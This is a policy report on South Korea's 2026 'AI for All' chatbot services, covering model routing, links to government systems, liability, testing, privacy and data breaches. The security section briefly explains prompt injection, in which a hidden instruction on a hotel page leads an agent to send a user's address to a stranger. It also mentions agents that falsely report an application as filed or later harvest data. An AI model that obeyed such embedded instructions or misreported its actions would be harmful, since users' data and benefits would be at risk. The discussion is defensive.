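Suppose a tenant's lease ends in March, and the landlord wants to raise the deposit by 8 percent and add a management fee. The tenant asks whether this is allowed and how to reply. The model has to find the current rules, check whether the new lease counts as a renewal under them, compare the increase with any legal limit and draft a polite letter. It may also need the old contract's terms on fees from the tenant. The task could take 3,000 tokens, and a mistake could cost the tenant a lot of money. Token Factory should send the question to a model that is good at reasoning and give it access to official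 information.

The type of request matters as well as its difficulty. A user who wants a 3D character needs NC AI's technology, even if the character is simple.

A question's difficulty can be hard to judge in advance. "Can I take these two medicines together?" is shorter than many questions about the weather, but a wrong answer could put someone in hospital. If Token Factory relied on length, it would send this question to the wrong model. KT would also feel more pressure to avoid using a large model for easy questions than a small model for hard ones. The first error wastes money, which KT will see in its accounts, while the second may produce a plausible wrong answer that neither KT nor the user notices.

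KT wants Token Factory to make token use at least 20 percent more efficient, according to 김. As an illustration, if 5 million people each made 30 requests a month, averaging 500 tokens per request, the service would use 75 billion tokens a month.

| Meaning of "20 percent better" | Tokens needed each month | Users KT could serve with 75 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 75 billion | 5 million |
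| 20 percent more work from each token | 62.5 billion | 6 million |
| 20 percent fewer tokens for the same work | 60 billion | 6.25 million |

On either reading, KT could serve at least a million more people without using more tokens, but that is far short of the increase it needs to reach its planned 2027 capacity of 20 million people.

Choosing cheaper models could save more than using fewer tokens. If a large model cost 10 won per 1,000 tokens and a small one cost 1 won, sending all 75 billion tokens through the large model would cost 750 million won a month. If Token Factory moved 80 percent of them to the small model, the bill would fall by 72 percent to 210 million won for the same number of tokens. These prices are invented, but real prices also differ widely between large and small models.

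The significance of a 20 percent improvement also depends on the baseline. It should be fairly easy to achieve over a system that sends everything to the model that uses the most tokens, and much harder over one that already chooses models sensibly. To show that Token Factory works, KT would need to publish its costs alongside some measure of accuracy, because a service can save tokens by giving worse replies.

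### The claim of 90 percent

Bae presented the advantages of the project he leads at a cabinet meeting on 1 December, two weeks before its launch. He said that developers had originally aimed to match free foreign AI services but had now reached at least 90 percent of the performance of paid ones. In the remarks that 김 reports, he did not name the foreign services or the tests, or say when the comparison was made.

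The missing details could change what the number means. If a paid foreign service answers 95 out of 100 everyday questions correctly and a Korean service answers 85 or 86, the Korean service reaches 90 percent of the foreign score but makes nearly three times as many mistakes. On a much harder test, the foreign service might answer 40 questions correctly and the Korean one 36, which is the same ratio, but users would hardly notice the difference.

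An average can also hide a serious weakness. If a service matched its foreign rival on eight kinds of task and did half as well on two others, its average would be 90 percent. Someone who used it for recipes and train times would think it was excellent, but a student who needed help with advanced mathematics might go back to ChatGPT.

Bae may have meant user ratings rather than test scores, since his ministry had said that users' experience mattered more than benchmarks. But a percentage is even harder to interpret for user ratings. In a blind comparison between two equally good services, users should prefer each about half the time. "90 percent" could therefore mean that users choose the service 45 percent of the time, which would be impressive. It could also mean that the service receives 90 percent as many stars, which could reflect a small or large difference in quality.

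SK Telecom's chief executive and a Kakao vice president both conceded in September that foreign models were ahead. According to 유, the government was reconsidering in August how the foundation model project works, because competition among Korean companies alone seemed unlikely to produce a winner in the global market. Bae's figure therefore seems closer to a summary of the best results than a typical one, although this evidence doesn't directly contradict it. A model can reach 90 percent of a rival's score and still be behind, and the Korean models may have improved during the autumn.

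Existing independent rankings are not enough to judge the services, because they mostly test one model at a time, while each AI for All service combines several models with search and partners' data. Even if A.X K2 ranked well below the models in paid foreign services, A.Dot All could give a better answer about a Korean housing benefit because it had the current rules. A service with access to a strong model could also give worse answers if it sent too many questions to a weak one to save money.

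Outside evaluators cannot test the finished services until they open on 15 December. A fair test would then be relatively inexpensive. Researchers could put the same 1,000 questions to each Korean service and to the paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in the same week, then ask Korean speakers to compare the answers without knowing which service produced them. Making 1,000 comparisons against each foreign service would give a margin of error of about three percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 45 percent preference from an even split. The researchers should report results separately for everyday questions, Korean public services and difficult reasoning, because Bae's figure could easily be too low for one of these and far too high for another.

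## How the services connect to government systems

An AI doesn't need special access to government systems to explain how to claim a Korean public benefit, because the rules are public. To file the claim for someone, it needs a connection to those systems, proof of the person's identity and a legal basis for using their records. All three operators have promised to handle applications eventually, but in late November the science ministry was still discussing access to public data with other ministries.

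### From explaining a benefit to claiming it

Suppose a new mother asks about financial support for postnatal care. The AI could connect to government systems at any of four levels, each requiring more than the one above it in the table.

| What the AI does | Data it needs | What the user agrees to | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the benefit | Current rules, deadlines and forms | Nothing beyond ordinary use of the chatbot | None beyond permission to reuse the information |
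| Works out whether she qualifies | Her address, the baby's birth date, perhaps household income | Use of the details she gives, and of any official records the AI checks | The Personal Information Protection Act, plus a basis for any office to share its records |
| Retrieves her records | An official document, such as a resident registration transcript | Release of that document to a particular recipient | A law that lets the office release it to that recipient |
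| Files the application | A completed form, supporting evidence and usually a bank account | The final form and its submission | The benefit's own rules on who may apply and how |

The Ministry of the Interior and Safety, which runs Government24, piloted AI Government24 for about three months from 9 March 2026. The pilot recommended services and told people how to apply. 최 reported on 30 June that it had 28.48 million cumulative users and 30.46 million queries. That is barely more than one query per user, so the ministry probably counted visits rather than different people. About 93 percent of users typed keywords instead of sentences, so the three operators should expect many queries as short as "transcript".

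Working out whether someone qualifies is harder because the AI needs facts about them. The new mother can type these in, but she may not know which income counts. Official records would be more reliable, but her consent may not be enough to obtain them. The Electronic Government Act lets people ask a public body to send records about themselves to another public body, a bank or certain other recipients. An AI company can receive the records directly only if it is one of the recipients the law allows.

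Filing an application sometimes passes less personal data through the AI than retrieving a certificate does. According to 이데일리's *산후조리비 신청 때 등본 안 내도 된다…1658개 행정서비스 서류 간소화* (2026), applicants for postnatal care or dementia treatment support no longer have to submit a resident registration transcript. If they consent, an official checks the details over the government's own network. The government had simplified the paperwork for 1,658 services in this way by the end of September.

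For those services, an agent could send the new mother's form and her consent without the operator ever receiving her household records. This protects her privacy better than fetching and attaching a certificate. The number of certificates an AI can issue is therefore a poor measure of how much paperwork it saves. Certificates matter most when the recipient is outside government, such as a bank or an employer.

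### One certificate, step by step

최 and 윤 report that SK Telecom is developing a link to Government24 and PASS that will let A.Dot All issue 83 kinds of certificate. They do not describe the steps between a request and a finished document, so the middle column below gives the usual procedure for an online certificate, and the last column marks what is undocumented for A.Dot All.

| Step | What usually has to happen | SK Telecom's plan |
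|---|---|---|
| Request | The user chooses the right certificate and what it should show | 83 kinds; the full list is undocumented |
| Identity check | The user approves a prompt in PASS with a PIN or fingerprint | PASS is part of the plan; the procedure is undocumented |
| Consent | The user agrees to the use of their information for this purpose | Undocumented |
| Retrieval | Government24 produces the certificate from the official register | Government24 is part of the plan; the technical method is undocumented |
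| Delivery | The user downloads or prints the certificate, or sends it on electronically | Undocumented |

Suppose a tenant needs a loan for a *jeonse* deposit, the large sum that many Korean tenants pay a landlord in place of monthly rent. He asks the AI for "my resident papers for the bank". He probably means one of two documents, a transcript that covers the whole household or an abstract that covers one person and can list previous addresses. If the AI picks the wrong one, the bank will turn him away even if every later step works. The AI should first ask what the bank requested.

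The next step is the identity check. SK Telecom wants its AI to help with this, but the tenant still has to approve the PASS prompt himself. The AI can start the check and continue once he has approved it. PASS is useful because only the person holding the phone is supposed to be able to approve the prompt. If the AI could approve it, anyone who gained control of the conversation could obtain the tenant's records.

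A household transcript also lists the tenant's family, which raises the question of whether the tenant can consent on their behalf. The safest design would keep the transcript away from the AI model. Government24 would send it directly to the tenant, and A.Dot All would receive only confirmation that the request had succeeded. If the model used the transcript to fill in a loan form, SK Telecom would be handling information about relatives who had never used the service.

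SK Telecom could retrieve certificates through an API, which would let the tenant stay in the conversation. Or it could simply send him to the right page on Government24, where he would do most of the work himself, much as he does now. Either could fairly be called a link to Government24, so the figure of 83 certificates is a poor guide to how much effort A.Dot All will save.

He then has to get the certificate to the bank in a form it will accept. Government24 certificates carry a number that recipients can use to check that a document is genuine. The AI must deliver the original file, since a screenshot or summary would probably be useless to the bank.

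The interior ministry and Naver already offer a similar service, AI Citizen Secretary, which handles about 100 kinds of official document and bookings for 1,200 kinds of public facility through chat, the Seoul Shinmun reported in August. Its users particularly liked getting papers for *jeonse* loans. AI for All's total of 83 documents does not look like an advance on this, though the two services may count documents differently. Public agents may set AI for All apart from foreign services, as Bae hopes, but they do not set it apart from Naver's service.

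### Changes to identity checks

The government may change the identity systems that these services rely on. It has been considering moving the mobile resident card service in PASS and similar apps into the state's own mobile ID, according to *정부 모바일 신분증 일원화 검토...PASS 이용자 55%가 반대* (심, 2026). In a civic group's survey, 55 percent of PASS card users opposed the idea. The card is separate from the prompt that people approve when they log in to a website, so the change might not affect SK Telecom's plan.

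The state's mobile ID, an obvious alternative to PASS, is of limited use online. *세금으로 만든 모바일 신분증, 부처 칸막이에 막혀 '반쪽' 전락* (김, 2026) explains that the ID has the same legal force as a physical card, but that separate ministries oversee identity cards and online identity checks and have been slow to connect the two. In July, Democratic Party lawmaker Kim Young-jin introduced an amendment to the Electronic Government Act that could help, but it was still in committee in mid-November. PASS is therefore a sensible choice for a December launch.

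### The 46 public AI services

AI for All is also meant to benefit from a wider government programme. The science and interior ministries are working with 27 central and local bodies on 46 public AI services, 31 due in 2026 and 15 in 2027, according to 김's report of the 1 December cabinet meeting. People will be able to use them in the apps and messengers they already have.

That description does not show that 31 services will work inside A.Dot All, Ieum Cube and Toktok Baksa on 15 December. A tax service that opens on the tax office's website in December would count towards the 31 even if none of the three operators connected to it. 김 gives examples from the programme but does not say which ones the operators will offer at launch.

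| Example | Will it work in the three services on 15 December? |
|---|---|
| Electronic certificates | Possibly in A.Dot All, where the function was still in development in late November |
| National tax advice | Unconfirmed; 2027 looks more likely |
| Personalised health management | Unconfirmed |
| Patent search | Unconfirmed |
| Detecting children and teenagers at risk | Unconfirmed; at least part of this work is for the authorities |

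The estimate for tax advice comes from another government list. In June, the science ministry presented ten AI projects for everyday life, which the law firm Shin & Kim describes in *국민 체감 AI 서비스 확산을 위한 「AI 민생 10대 프로젝트」 본격 착수* (2026). One is a service with the National Tax Service that will give personalised tax advice by phone and chatbot. NIPA plans to connect the results of existing projects like this to AI for All from 2027. The tax service could open this year, but people might have to wait to reach it through KakaoTalk.

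The ten projects differ greatly in what they would need from a chatbot. One will follow the prices of farm produce, recommend the best place nearby to buy it and suggest substitute ingredients. An operator could add this fairly easily, since it needs the user's location but no official records. Another covers combined permits, which may require decisions from several offices. The child protection project includes software that automatically finds and analyses sexual exploitation material, a task that chatbot users would not request.

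최 (2026), in *[2026 공공AI 박람회] 〈중〉 AI 민주정부, 청사진을 넘어 현장으로* describes other government lists, with 30 core tasks for AI in government and 12 smaller projects meant to get central and local bodies started. Some of these probably overlap with the 46, so adding the totals would exaggerate how much is planned.

### Notices, documents and phone calls

KT wants to tell people about public benefits they could claim, without waiting for them to ask, and later to add help with farming and starting a business. The state already sends notices through its Citizen Secretary, which has 19 million users and will offer 130 kinds of notice this year, 19 of them new, according to *1900만 명 쓰는 국민비서…생활밀착형 행정 알림 19종 확대* (한, 2026). The new ones include reminders to renew a personal customs code, unsafe food recalls and decisions on workplace injury compensation.

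Most of these notices are based on information an office already has. Finding a benefit that someone has never claimed is harder, and KT has less information than the state. Suppose a benefit is open to households earning under 4 million won a month, and a user has told Ieum Cube that he earns 3 million. If his wife earns 2 million, they don't qualify, but the AI has no information about her salary. It could send him a notice suggesting that he qualifies, and he could waste time on the paperwork. It could also miss a benefit because he never mentioned caring for his father.

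KT would do better to pass on notices from the state's benefit alert service, 혜택알리미, if the government let it and the user agreed. KT could then concentrate on showing the notices where people will see them and explaining what to do next. 박 reported in August 2026, in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*, that the interior ministry plans to join 혜택알리미 with Government24 and the Citizen Secretary from 2027.

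Kakao plans to let people apply for public documents, make bookings and pay without leaving the conversation, according to Kim's September account. It has a head start because it is already testing its own version of the AI Citizen Secretary with the interior ministry. That version also accepts spoken requests.

LG CNS is responsible for linking Kakao's service to public data and systems. In June, *삼성SDS·LG CNS·카카오 등 총출동…공공 행정도 '에이전틱 AI' 시대 개막* (남, 2026) named both LG CNS and Kakao among the companies competing for public-sector AI work, including agents that carry out administrative tasks. Two months later they were in the same consortium. LG CNS's background makes Kakao's plans more believable, but the consortium has said little about which government systems it will connect, or when.

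SK Telecom has the most unusual plan for offices that offer no API. 최 and 윤 report that its AI will telephone public offices, as well as shops, to check information for users. This could work well for checking opening hours or whether an applicant has to appear in person. It is much less suitable for anything personal, because an official who answers the phone can't easily tell whether the AI represents the person it names. The calls will mostly help SK Telecom explain services, and few will result in an application being filed.

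The calls would also take up officials' time. If 1 percent of 5 million users asked for one three-minute call a month, public offices would spend 2,500 hours a month answering them. Many users would ask the same questions, so SK Telecom could save answers to general questions and reuse them until they might be out of date. For offices that receive many calls, an API or even an accurate web page would be better.

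### What the ministries still had to agree

In September, the government said it would support links to public-data APIs through talks with the interior and health ministries (Han and Shin, 2026, *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*). As of 26 November, less than three weeks before the launch, the science ministry was still pursuing talks with other ministries on linking public data, according to 최 and 윤. 최 and 윤 do not say which data were under discussion or what remained unresolved.

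"Public data" can mean several things, and progress on one may not help with another. In July, the government set a target of opening 100 core public datasets by the end of the year (안, 2026, *이재명 정부 2년차, “손에 잡히는 성과” 속도전…연말까지 47개 중앙기관에 '온-AI' 도입*). Open datasets can help an AI give better explanations, but they will not let it see a user's tax record or submit a welfare claim, because those tasks involve personal information and usually a particular office's system.

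Any agreement on such connections has to cover request volumes, rule changes and outages. An office may need to know how many requests to expect, since the operators together hope to have about 15 million monthly users by the end of the year. The operators need a way to learn of rule changes. If a benefit's income limit rises on 1 January and the AI keeps using the old one for a week, it will wrongly discourage newly eligible people from applying. If all three services depended on Government24, an outage there would disrupt them all at once.

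The interior ministry is also building similar services itself. It plans to let people obtain certificates by talking to an AI on Government24, in phases that start late this year with popular documents such as resident transcripts and land registers. *말로 민원 신청하고 서류 발급까지…행안부, 'AI정부24' 연말 고도화* (한, 2026) reports that the ministry also wants more personalised services and better support for people who struggle with digital technology. From 2027, the ministry's AI Citizen Secretary is supposed to offer all this in one place.

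The tenant looking for his transcript could soon have at least five AI services to choose from: the three AI for All services, Naver's, and Government24's. This is wasteful if each needs a separate connection to the same register. It could work well if the interior ministry maintained one thoroughly tested connection and everyone else used it. The operators could then compete on how well they understand people and explain things, where competition is most useful. The July plan pointed in that direction. Kim and Han reported that AI for All's public agents would work with the Citizen Secretary.

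### Why most agents follow in 2027

The planned dates fit together roughly as follows.

| When | Planned step |
|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Government24 starts issuing certificates by conversation, in phases |
| 15 December 2026 | The three AI for All services open, with chatbots at the centre |
| By the end of 2026 | 31 of the 46 public AI services |
| 2027 | The other 15 public AI services |
| From 2027 | Specialised agents in AI for All, including rail booking and benefit guidance |
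| From 2027 | The interior ministry's single AI Citizen Secretary |

최 and 윤 attribute the gradual approach to growing concern about the side effects of AI agents. The unfinished talks on public data probably also contributed, since an agent without a connection to government systems can do little more than a chatbot. The tight schedule was probably another factor.

Booking a seat on KTX, Korea's high-speed railway, shows why the extra time is worthwhile. If a chatbot gives the wrong departure time for a train from Seoul to Busan, the person may notice when they go to buy a ticket. An agent has to find a free seat, hold it, take payment and issue the ticket. If it books the wrong Friday, the traveller has paid for the wrong train and may have to pay a cancellation fee, and the right train may be full by then. The agent also has to handle cases where the payment goes through but the ticket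 never arrives, because trying again could charge the traveller twice.

NIPA also lists benefit guidance for 2027, which casts some doubt on whether KT's notices will be ready in December. KT may have a simpler version ready by then, based on what users tell it, and leave a fuller agent for later. If so, it should tell users that the early notices are suggestions and that no government office has checked their eligibility.

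Bae told the cabinet on 1 December that the government would add services in stages and that the final form might not arrive until 2027, though he thought people would already find the December version impressive compared with foreign services. Starting with chatbots is the right decision for the first users, who would otherwise have tested unfinished agents on their own benefits.

### If an application goes wrong

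Responsibility could fall on different people depending on how the AI fails. It might tell the new mother that she has a year to claim postnatal support when the limit is six months. It might enter the wrong address, causing the office to turn her down. Or it might tell her that it has applied when the government's system received nothing.

The operators' terms of service should answer some of these questions when the services open, and their agreements with the government may also contain relevant rules. General Korean law already answers part of them. Under the State Compensation Act, the state or a local government must pay for damage that officials cause by breaking the law deliberately or through negligence. The Act could help if an official mishandled a correct application. It would be much harder to use if a private company's chatbot misinformed an applicant and the government office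 then applied its deadline correctly.

She might have a claim against the operator instead. The law on standard contract terms does not let a company exclude liability for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. A single misread deadline may not amount to either, and the operator could point to a warning that users should check important answers. She would also have to show that she would have received the money if the AI had given her the right date, and few people would go to court for a modest benefit.

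Mistakes on a form are often easier to correct. Under the Civil Petitions Treatment Act, an office that receives an incomplete application must give the applicant a reasonable time to complete it. But the office may not notice a wrong answer that seems plausible. If the AI understates an applicant's household income and she receives money she was not entitled to, the state can ask her to repay it, regardless of who entered the figure.

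Asking users to approve the finished form is necessary, but it shifts some of the risk onto them. Someone who reads a short summary on a screen can reasonably take responsibility for it, but an older person who listens to twenty answers over the phone and says yes at the end has hardly checked anything. The AI should read back the few answers that decide the result, such as income and address, and ask the user to confirm each one separately.

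When an application never arrives, the main difficulty is proving what happened. The AI should not tell anyone that it has applied until the government's system returns a receipt number, and it should give the user that number. If the office later loses the application, the user can prove that it was submitted. If there is no number, the fault probably lies with the operator or one of its partners. The operator should also keep copies of the approved form and the rules the AI relied on.

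Several companies may contribute to a single failure. In A.Dot All, Persona AI supplies the public agent, another company's model may write the answer, and Government24 handles the certificate. Users cannot be expected to work out which one made the mistake, so SK Telecom should accept the complaint and settle the cost with its partners afterwards. KT and Kakao should do the same for their own services.

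The interior ministry also plans an ethics standard and an impact assessment for public AI, according to 박, who does not say whether they would apply to private operators. These measures could help prevent errors, but someone who has lost a benefit because of one will need a person at the operator who can correct the application before the deadline.

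## Testing, privacy and security before launch

Two weeks before the planned launch, the ministry was running a beta test and a red-team exercise, and was still forming a team to handle public feedback. It does not appear to have published how many people tested the services or what they found.

### The checks so far

The government scheduled its first private inspection for 16 October. Officials planned to examine each consortium's beta version and how it would run the service, 김 reported on 14 October. The closed beta also began on 16 October, according to 유, so the operators would have had little time to fix any problems the inspectors found before testing started.

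In July, Lee Jong-geun said companies could open their beta tests to the whole public if they were ready, 안 reported. The ministry and the operators instead began with a limited group, mainly staff of the consortium companies and of public bodies. This was cautious, since an early fault would affect few people. But it was a weaker test of how the service would work for the wider public, because employees of an AI company know how to phrase a request and few of them are elderly.

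A small test can also miss rare failures. If testers made 10,000 requests and saw no serious failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. If 15 million people each made 30 requests a month, that rate would mean 135,000 serious failures a month.

A red team tries to make a system fail, for example by tricking a chatbot into revealing another user's details, or by asking about a benefit in a misleading way to see whether it invents a rule. By 1 December the ministry had a red team looking for weaknesses in AI for All, 김 reported from that day's cabinet meeting. The ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency had published a guide to red-teaming AI systems in July, according to ZDNet Korea, but the ministry has not said whether the team is following it.

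It has not named the team's members either. Selectstar, a Korean company, does this work for AI services that businesses already use. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ “대출 된다”는 AI 오답 잡는다…셀렉트스타의 'AI 안전검사' 현장*, describes its search for errors such as a chatbot wrongly telling a customer that a loan is available. Selectstar has relevant skills, but it belongs to SK Telecom's consortium, so it would not be an independent judge of A.Dot All. The AI Safety Institute, a state body that is building a national system of safety tests, would be a more neutral choice.

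NIPA was still discussing privacy and safeguards with the three consortia on 26 November, according to 최 and 윤. That is late for a chatbot due less than three weeks later, but reasonable for agents that will mostly arrive in 2027. *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비…NIPA "안전조치 강화* (이, 2026) connects the expected tightening of safeguards to the growing popularity of AI agents such as Pickle. NIPA has not published a list of the safeguards it wants.

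The feedback team is the least developed of these measures. The ministry has not said how large it will be, how people will reach it, or whether it can order an operator to correct a fault.

### The main risks

| Risk | Example | Safeguard announced |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts wrongly | The AI pays for the wrong night at a hotel | SK Telecom says users will give final approval; most agents will wait until 2027 |
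| Someone poses as the user | A relative rings the AI from a pensioner's phone and asks about her benefits | SK Telecom plans to use PASS for certificates; in October it was still reviewing problems with identity checks |
| An outside agent takes personal data | A trip planner collects a user's questions about an illness | Kakao is preparing a system to vet outside agents |
| The chatbot gives false advice | It tells a man the wrong way to claim the basic pension | Red-team tests; the ministry plans rules on complaints and usage records |

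The user's final approval is a good safeguard against a wrong booking if they see the date, price and cancellation terms first, but a much weaker one if they see only a prompt to go ahead. A spending limit would reduce the damage from a mistake, but no operator appears to have announced one.

Impersonation is a particular problem for telephone services. A caller's number doesn't show who is holding the phone, and software can now imitate a voice from a short recording. SK Telecom should therefore require a PASS prompt or an equally strong identity check for access to anything in a person's records.

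According to 김's October report, Kakao's system has to stop outside agents from reading personal data without permission or otherwise harming users. A security check before release will catch some bad agents, but it is less effective against agents that change later. Many agents rely on a server the developer controls, so a trip planner could pass the review and start collecting more data a month later.

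A legitimate agent can also leak personal data. For example, it may read a hotel's web page where someone has hidden an instruction to send the user's address to a stranger. AI models sometimes follow such instructions because they receive the page and the user's request as one stream of text. This attack is called prompt injection, and nobody has a complete defence against it. Kakao can limit the harm by giving each agent only the information it needs. A trip planner needs the dates and the number of travellers, but not the rest of the conversation.

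Kim Jang-gyeom, a People Power Party lawmaker, raised the pension example at a parliamentary audit of the ministry on 23 October. He argued that with several companies and models behind each service, nobody could tell who was responsible for a mistake. The National Assembly Research Service had already warned in a report that users would find it hard to get compensation.

In a written reply that Seo reported on 6 November, the ministry said it would discuss terms of use requiring the companies to accept users' complaints, investigate them and handle compensation. It was also considering a procedure that would let users view their conversation records or get them from the company, so they could prove what the AI told them. The ministry had not yet agreed either measure with the operators. Kim wants users to have a legal right to the records, rather than a recommendation that companies provide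 them.

### What happens to conversations

Under a rule Lee set out in July, the operators will store and manage users' data and are responsible if it leaks. He said they could use the data to improve their services if they got the user's consent or removed identifying details. He added that the government would watch closely because this is a state project.

Improving a service probably includes training models on conversations, though Lee did not say so. Bae suggested in December that people might earn mileage for sharing their data, which implies that sharing would be optional. The operators do not appear to have published how long they will keep conversations, or whether someone who refuses consent will get the same service.

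Identifying details are harder to remove from conversations than from a table of names and addresses. If a user writes that she is the only dentist on a small island and has just learned that she has cancer, deleting her name does little to protect her. An operator would also have to remove the island or the job, and software can easily miss such combinations.

The promise of access to usage records is a reason to keep them longer. Deleting conversations after 30 days would limit the damage from a leak, but a user who discovers after a year that he missed a pension payment would have lost his evidence. The operators could let users download their own records and keep for longer only the exchanges that led to an application.

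The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, does not appear to have issued a public assessment of AI for All. Its chair, Song Kyung-hee, met the chief executives of SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, but not Kakao, on 28 September to discuss their privacy records. 박 (2026), in *통신 3사 CEO, 보안사고 예방 직접 챙긴다…"국민 신뢰 쌓을것*, reported that the companies would build privacy protection into AI services from the design stage. 안 (2026), in *개인정보 보호, CEO가 직접 챙긴다"…개보위, 이통3사 실태점검 추진(종합)*, reported that the commission plans to inspect their progress and is considering publishing the results.

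The commission also reviews some new AI services before they launch, if the company asks. In November it reported that six reviewed services had all put the agreed protections in place, and that one had cut the time it kept its main personal data by more than 75 percent, according to ZDNet Korea. The scheme would suit AI for All well, but none of the operators has announced using it.

### What the law requires

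South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and its transparency rules clearly apply to all three services. An operator must tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI, and must label what the AI produces. These duties cover only users, so the Act may not require the AI to identify itself to a restaurant owner who answers a call from SK Telecom's A.Dot All. SK Telecom plans to have it do so anyway.

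The Act has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, which covers certain uses in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, and decisions by public bodies on who qualifies for a service. Companies must check in advance whether their system is high-impact. If it is, they need a risk management plan, human supervision and a way to explain the system's results. A chatbot that describes the basic pension probably isn't high-impact, but an agent probably would be if an office adopted its eligibility finding as the office's own decision.

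Further safety duties apply to models whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. If A.X K2 activates about 44 billion parameters, an estimate based on its predecessor, it would reach the threshold only after training on about 380 trillion tokens. Korean developers have reported training on tens of trillions of tokens at most, so these duties almost certainly do not apply to the Korean models in AI for All.

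The penalties under the Act are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which covers the December launch.

The operators have many more obligations under the Personal Information Protection Act. They need a legal basis for collecting personal data, and separate consent for sensitive data such as health information unless another law allows its use. They can handle resident registration numbers only where the law specifically permits it. They must secure the data and, after a leak, tell the people affected within 72 hours. People can also ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision that seriously affects them, and in some cases refuse the decision.

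These rules are complicated to apply in a consortium of 15 to 20 companies. If Persona AI handles a request on SK Telecom's behalf, SK Telecom has to supervise it and disclose the arrangement. If a partner receives the data for its own purposes, the user normally has to consent to that transfer separately. A single "I agree" button at sign-up would be a poor way to cover both situations. Stricter rules take effect in March 2027, and the commission is still working out the details.

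### The breaches at SK Telecom and KT

| | SK Telecom | KT |
|---|---|---|
| Came to light | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| People affected | About 23.2 million | 16,647 |
| Data exposed | Phone numbers, subscriber identity numbers, SIM authentication keys | Phone numbers, subscriber and device identity numbers |
| Confirmed theft of money | None | About 240 million won from 368 people |
| Fine | 134.8 billion won | 53.98 billion won |
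| Fine as a share of relevant sales | About 1.4 percent | About 0.9 percent |

The commission fined SK Telecom in August 2025. It found that attackers had first entered the company's systems in 2021, that SK Telecom had not properly separated its internal networks, and that it had stored the SIM authentication keys without encryption. With those keys, a criminal might have been able to copy a customer's SIM. SK Telecom replaced SIM cards for free, waived cancellation fees for a time and halved customers' August bills. It rejected a mediation panel's proposal that it pay 300,000 won to each of about 4,000 people who had applied. In January 2026 it challenged the fine in court.

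The attack on KT was smaller but involved theft. 안 (2026), in *개인정보위, KT에 과징금 539.8억…"불법 펨토셀로 1만6647명 정보 유출*, explains how it worked. KT installs femtocells, small base stations that improve a weak mobile signal, for some internet customers. The attackers copied the security certificate from a lost femtocell to their own device, which KT's network then accepted as genuine. Nearby phones connected through the device, and the attackers combined the numbers they intercepted with names and birth dates from elsewhere. They then ordered small purchases charged to the victims' phone accounts and captured the verification codes sent by text or automated call.

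KT had made the certificates valid for ten years and allowed connections from any internet address, including foreign ones. The attackers used its network for about 11 months, and KT noticed only after customers complained about the charges. KT argued that nobody could have predicted such a new kind of attack. The commission disagreed because researchers had warned about femtocells for years and basic access controls would have prevented the attack.

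The commission fined KT at a lower rate than SK Telecom because the breach was local and exposed less data, although it counted the stolen money against the company, according to 박 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] KT 과징금 부과율 0.9%…'매우 중대한 위반' 피했다*. It also ordered KT to check its wireless equipment for weaknesses and strengthen access controls. KT offered free SIM replacement and waived cancellation fees for two weeks. It had until December to decide whether to challenge the fine in court, 박 (2026) reported in *KT, 펨토셀 과징금 행정소송 본격 검토...개인정보위 의결서 수령*.

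### Trusting the operators with public-service data

The commission's findings concern mobile networks, and neither breach involved an AI chatbot, so the findings do not show that A.Dot All or Ieum Cube has the same weaknesses. Since the breaches, SK Telecom has committed 700 billion won to data protection over five years, and KT 2.2 trillion won, although KT's figure includes modernising its older computer systems.

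The KT case is relevant to AI for All because the attackers defeated a common identity check. If an operator texted someone a code before reading out their benefit records, the same method could expose those records. The SK Telecom case matters more for its scale, since a single failure affected nearly half the population. A national AI service could hold far more revealing information than a phone number.

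KT's conduct after another attack is more worrying than the femtocell breach. It knew that malicious software had infected 38 of its servers in March 2024 but did not tell the government, and in 2025 it deleted logs from some of them. It first told the commission that it had kept no copies, then produced some after a forensic examination showed the deletions. The commission referred KT to the police for obstructing its investigation. It also asked investigators to look into LG Uplus, a member of Kakao's consortium, which had reinstalled or discarded servers linked to a suspected leak before the commission's inquiry began.

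Under the July rule, the operators hold the data, so the public will often depend on them to discover and report a leak. Fines for poor security do not solve this if a company can gain by destroying the evidence. The commission wants to amend the law so that it can fine companies up to 3 percent of their total sales for concealing or destroying evidence, even if they do so before an investigation begins.

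Choosing other companies would not have removed the risk of a data breach. The Personal Information Protection Commission fined Kakao 15.1 billion won in 2024 over a leak from KakaoTalk's open chat rooms, and in 2025 the National Intelligence Service confirmed that hackers had access to the government's document system for almost three years. Operators can protect users better by holding less personal data, for example by having an agent file an application without receiving the applicant's household records.

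## Who pays, and how much computing power there is

In 2026 the state is supplying the operators with processors, and the operators are paying for most other things. The state plans to cover part of their running costs from 2027. On 1 December, two weeks before the launch, the president questioned whether the service should be free.

### The processors for 2026

The government is providing the three operators with a total of 512 Nvidia B200 processors this year. 서 wrote in September that each consortium would get 512, or 1,536 in all, but this was almost certainly a mistake. 김 gave 512 as the total for the three companies on 28 August, and Money Today's *'AI Blueprint for All' SKT, Kakao, KT Aim to Secure 5 Million* gave the same total after the kick-off meeting.

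Under the ministry's July plan, the top-ranked operator would get a double share of 256, and the other two would get 128 each. The ministry does not appear to have confirmed that it kept to this split, and it has not published the rankings. Kim Kyung-man, its head of AI policy, said in September that the winners' scores were nearly identical and noticeably higher than those of the losing bidders (Han and Shin, 2026, *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation to Simultaneously Launch 'AI for Everyone' Service*). So if the ministry followed its July plan, one operator received twice as much computing power as each of the other two despite scoring only slightly higher.

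One copy of SK Telecom's A.X K2 could fill most of the memory of four B200 processors, and the processors also need memory for every conversation in progress. If SK Telecom used eight processors for each copy, a share of 128 would hold 16 copies and a share of 256 would hold 32. Filling either share with A.X K2 would leave no room for the other companies' models that SK Telecom must also use, so it would have to run those elsewhere.

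### The money for 2027

The government's 2027 budget proposal includes 250 billion won for AI for All. Kim Kyung-man explained in September how the ministry would divide it.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leasing about 2,000 B200 processors | About 170 billion won |
| Direct support for the operators, 10 billion won each | 30 billion won |
| Expanding AI agents | About 50 billion won |

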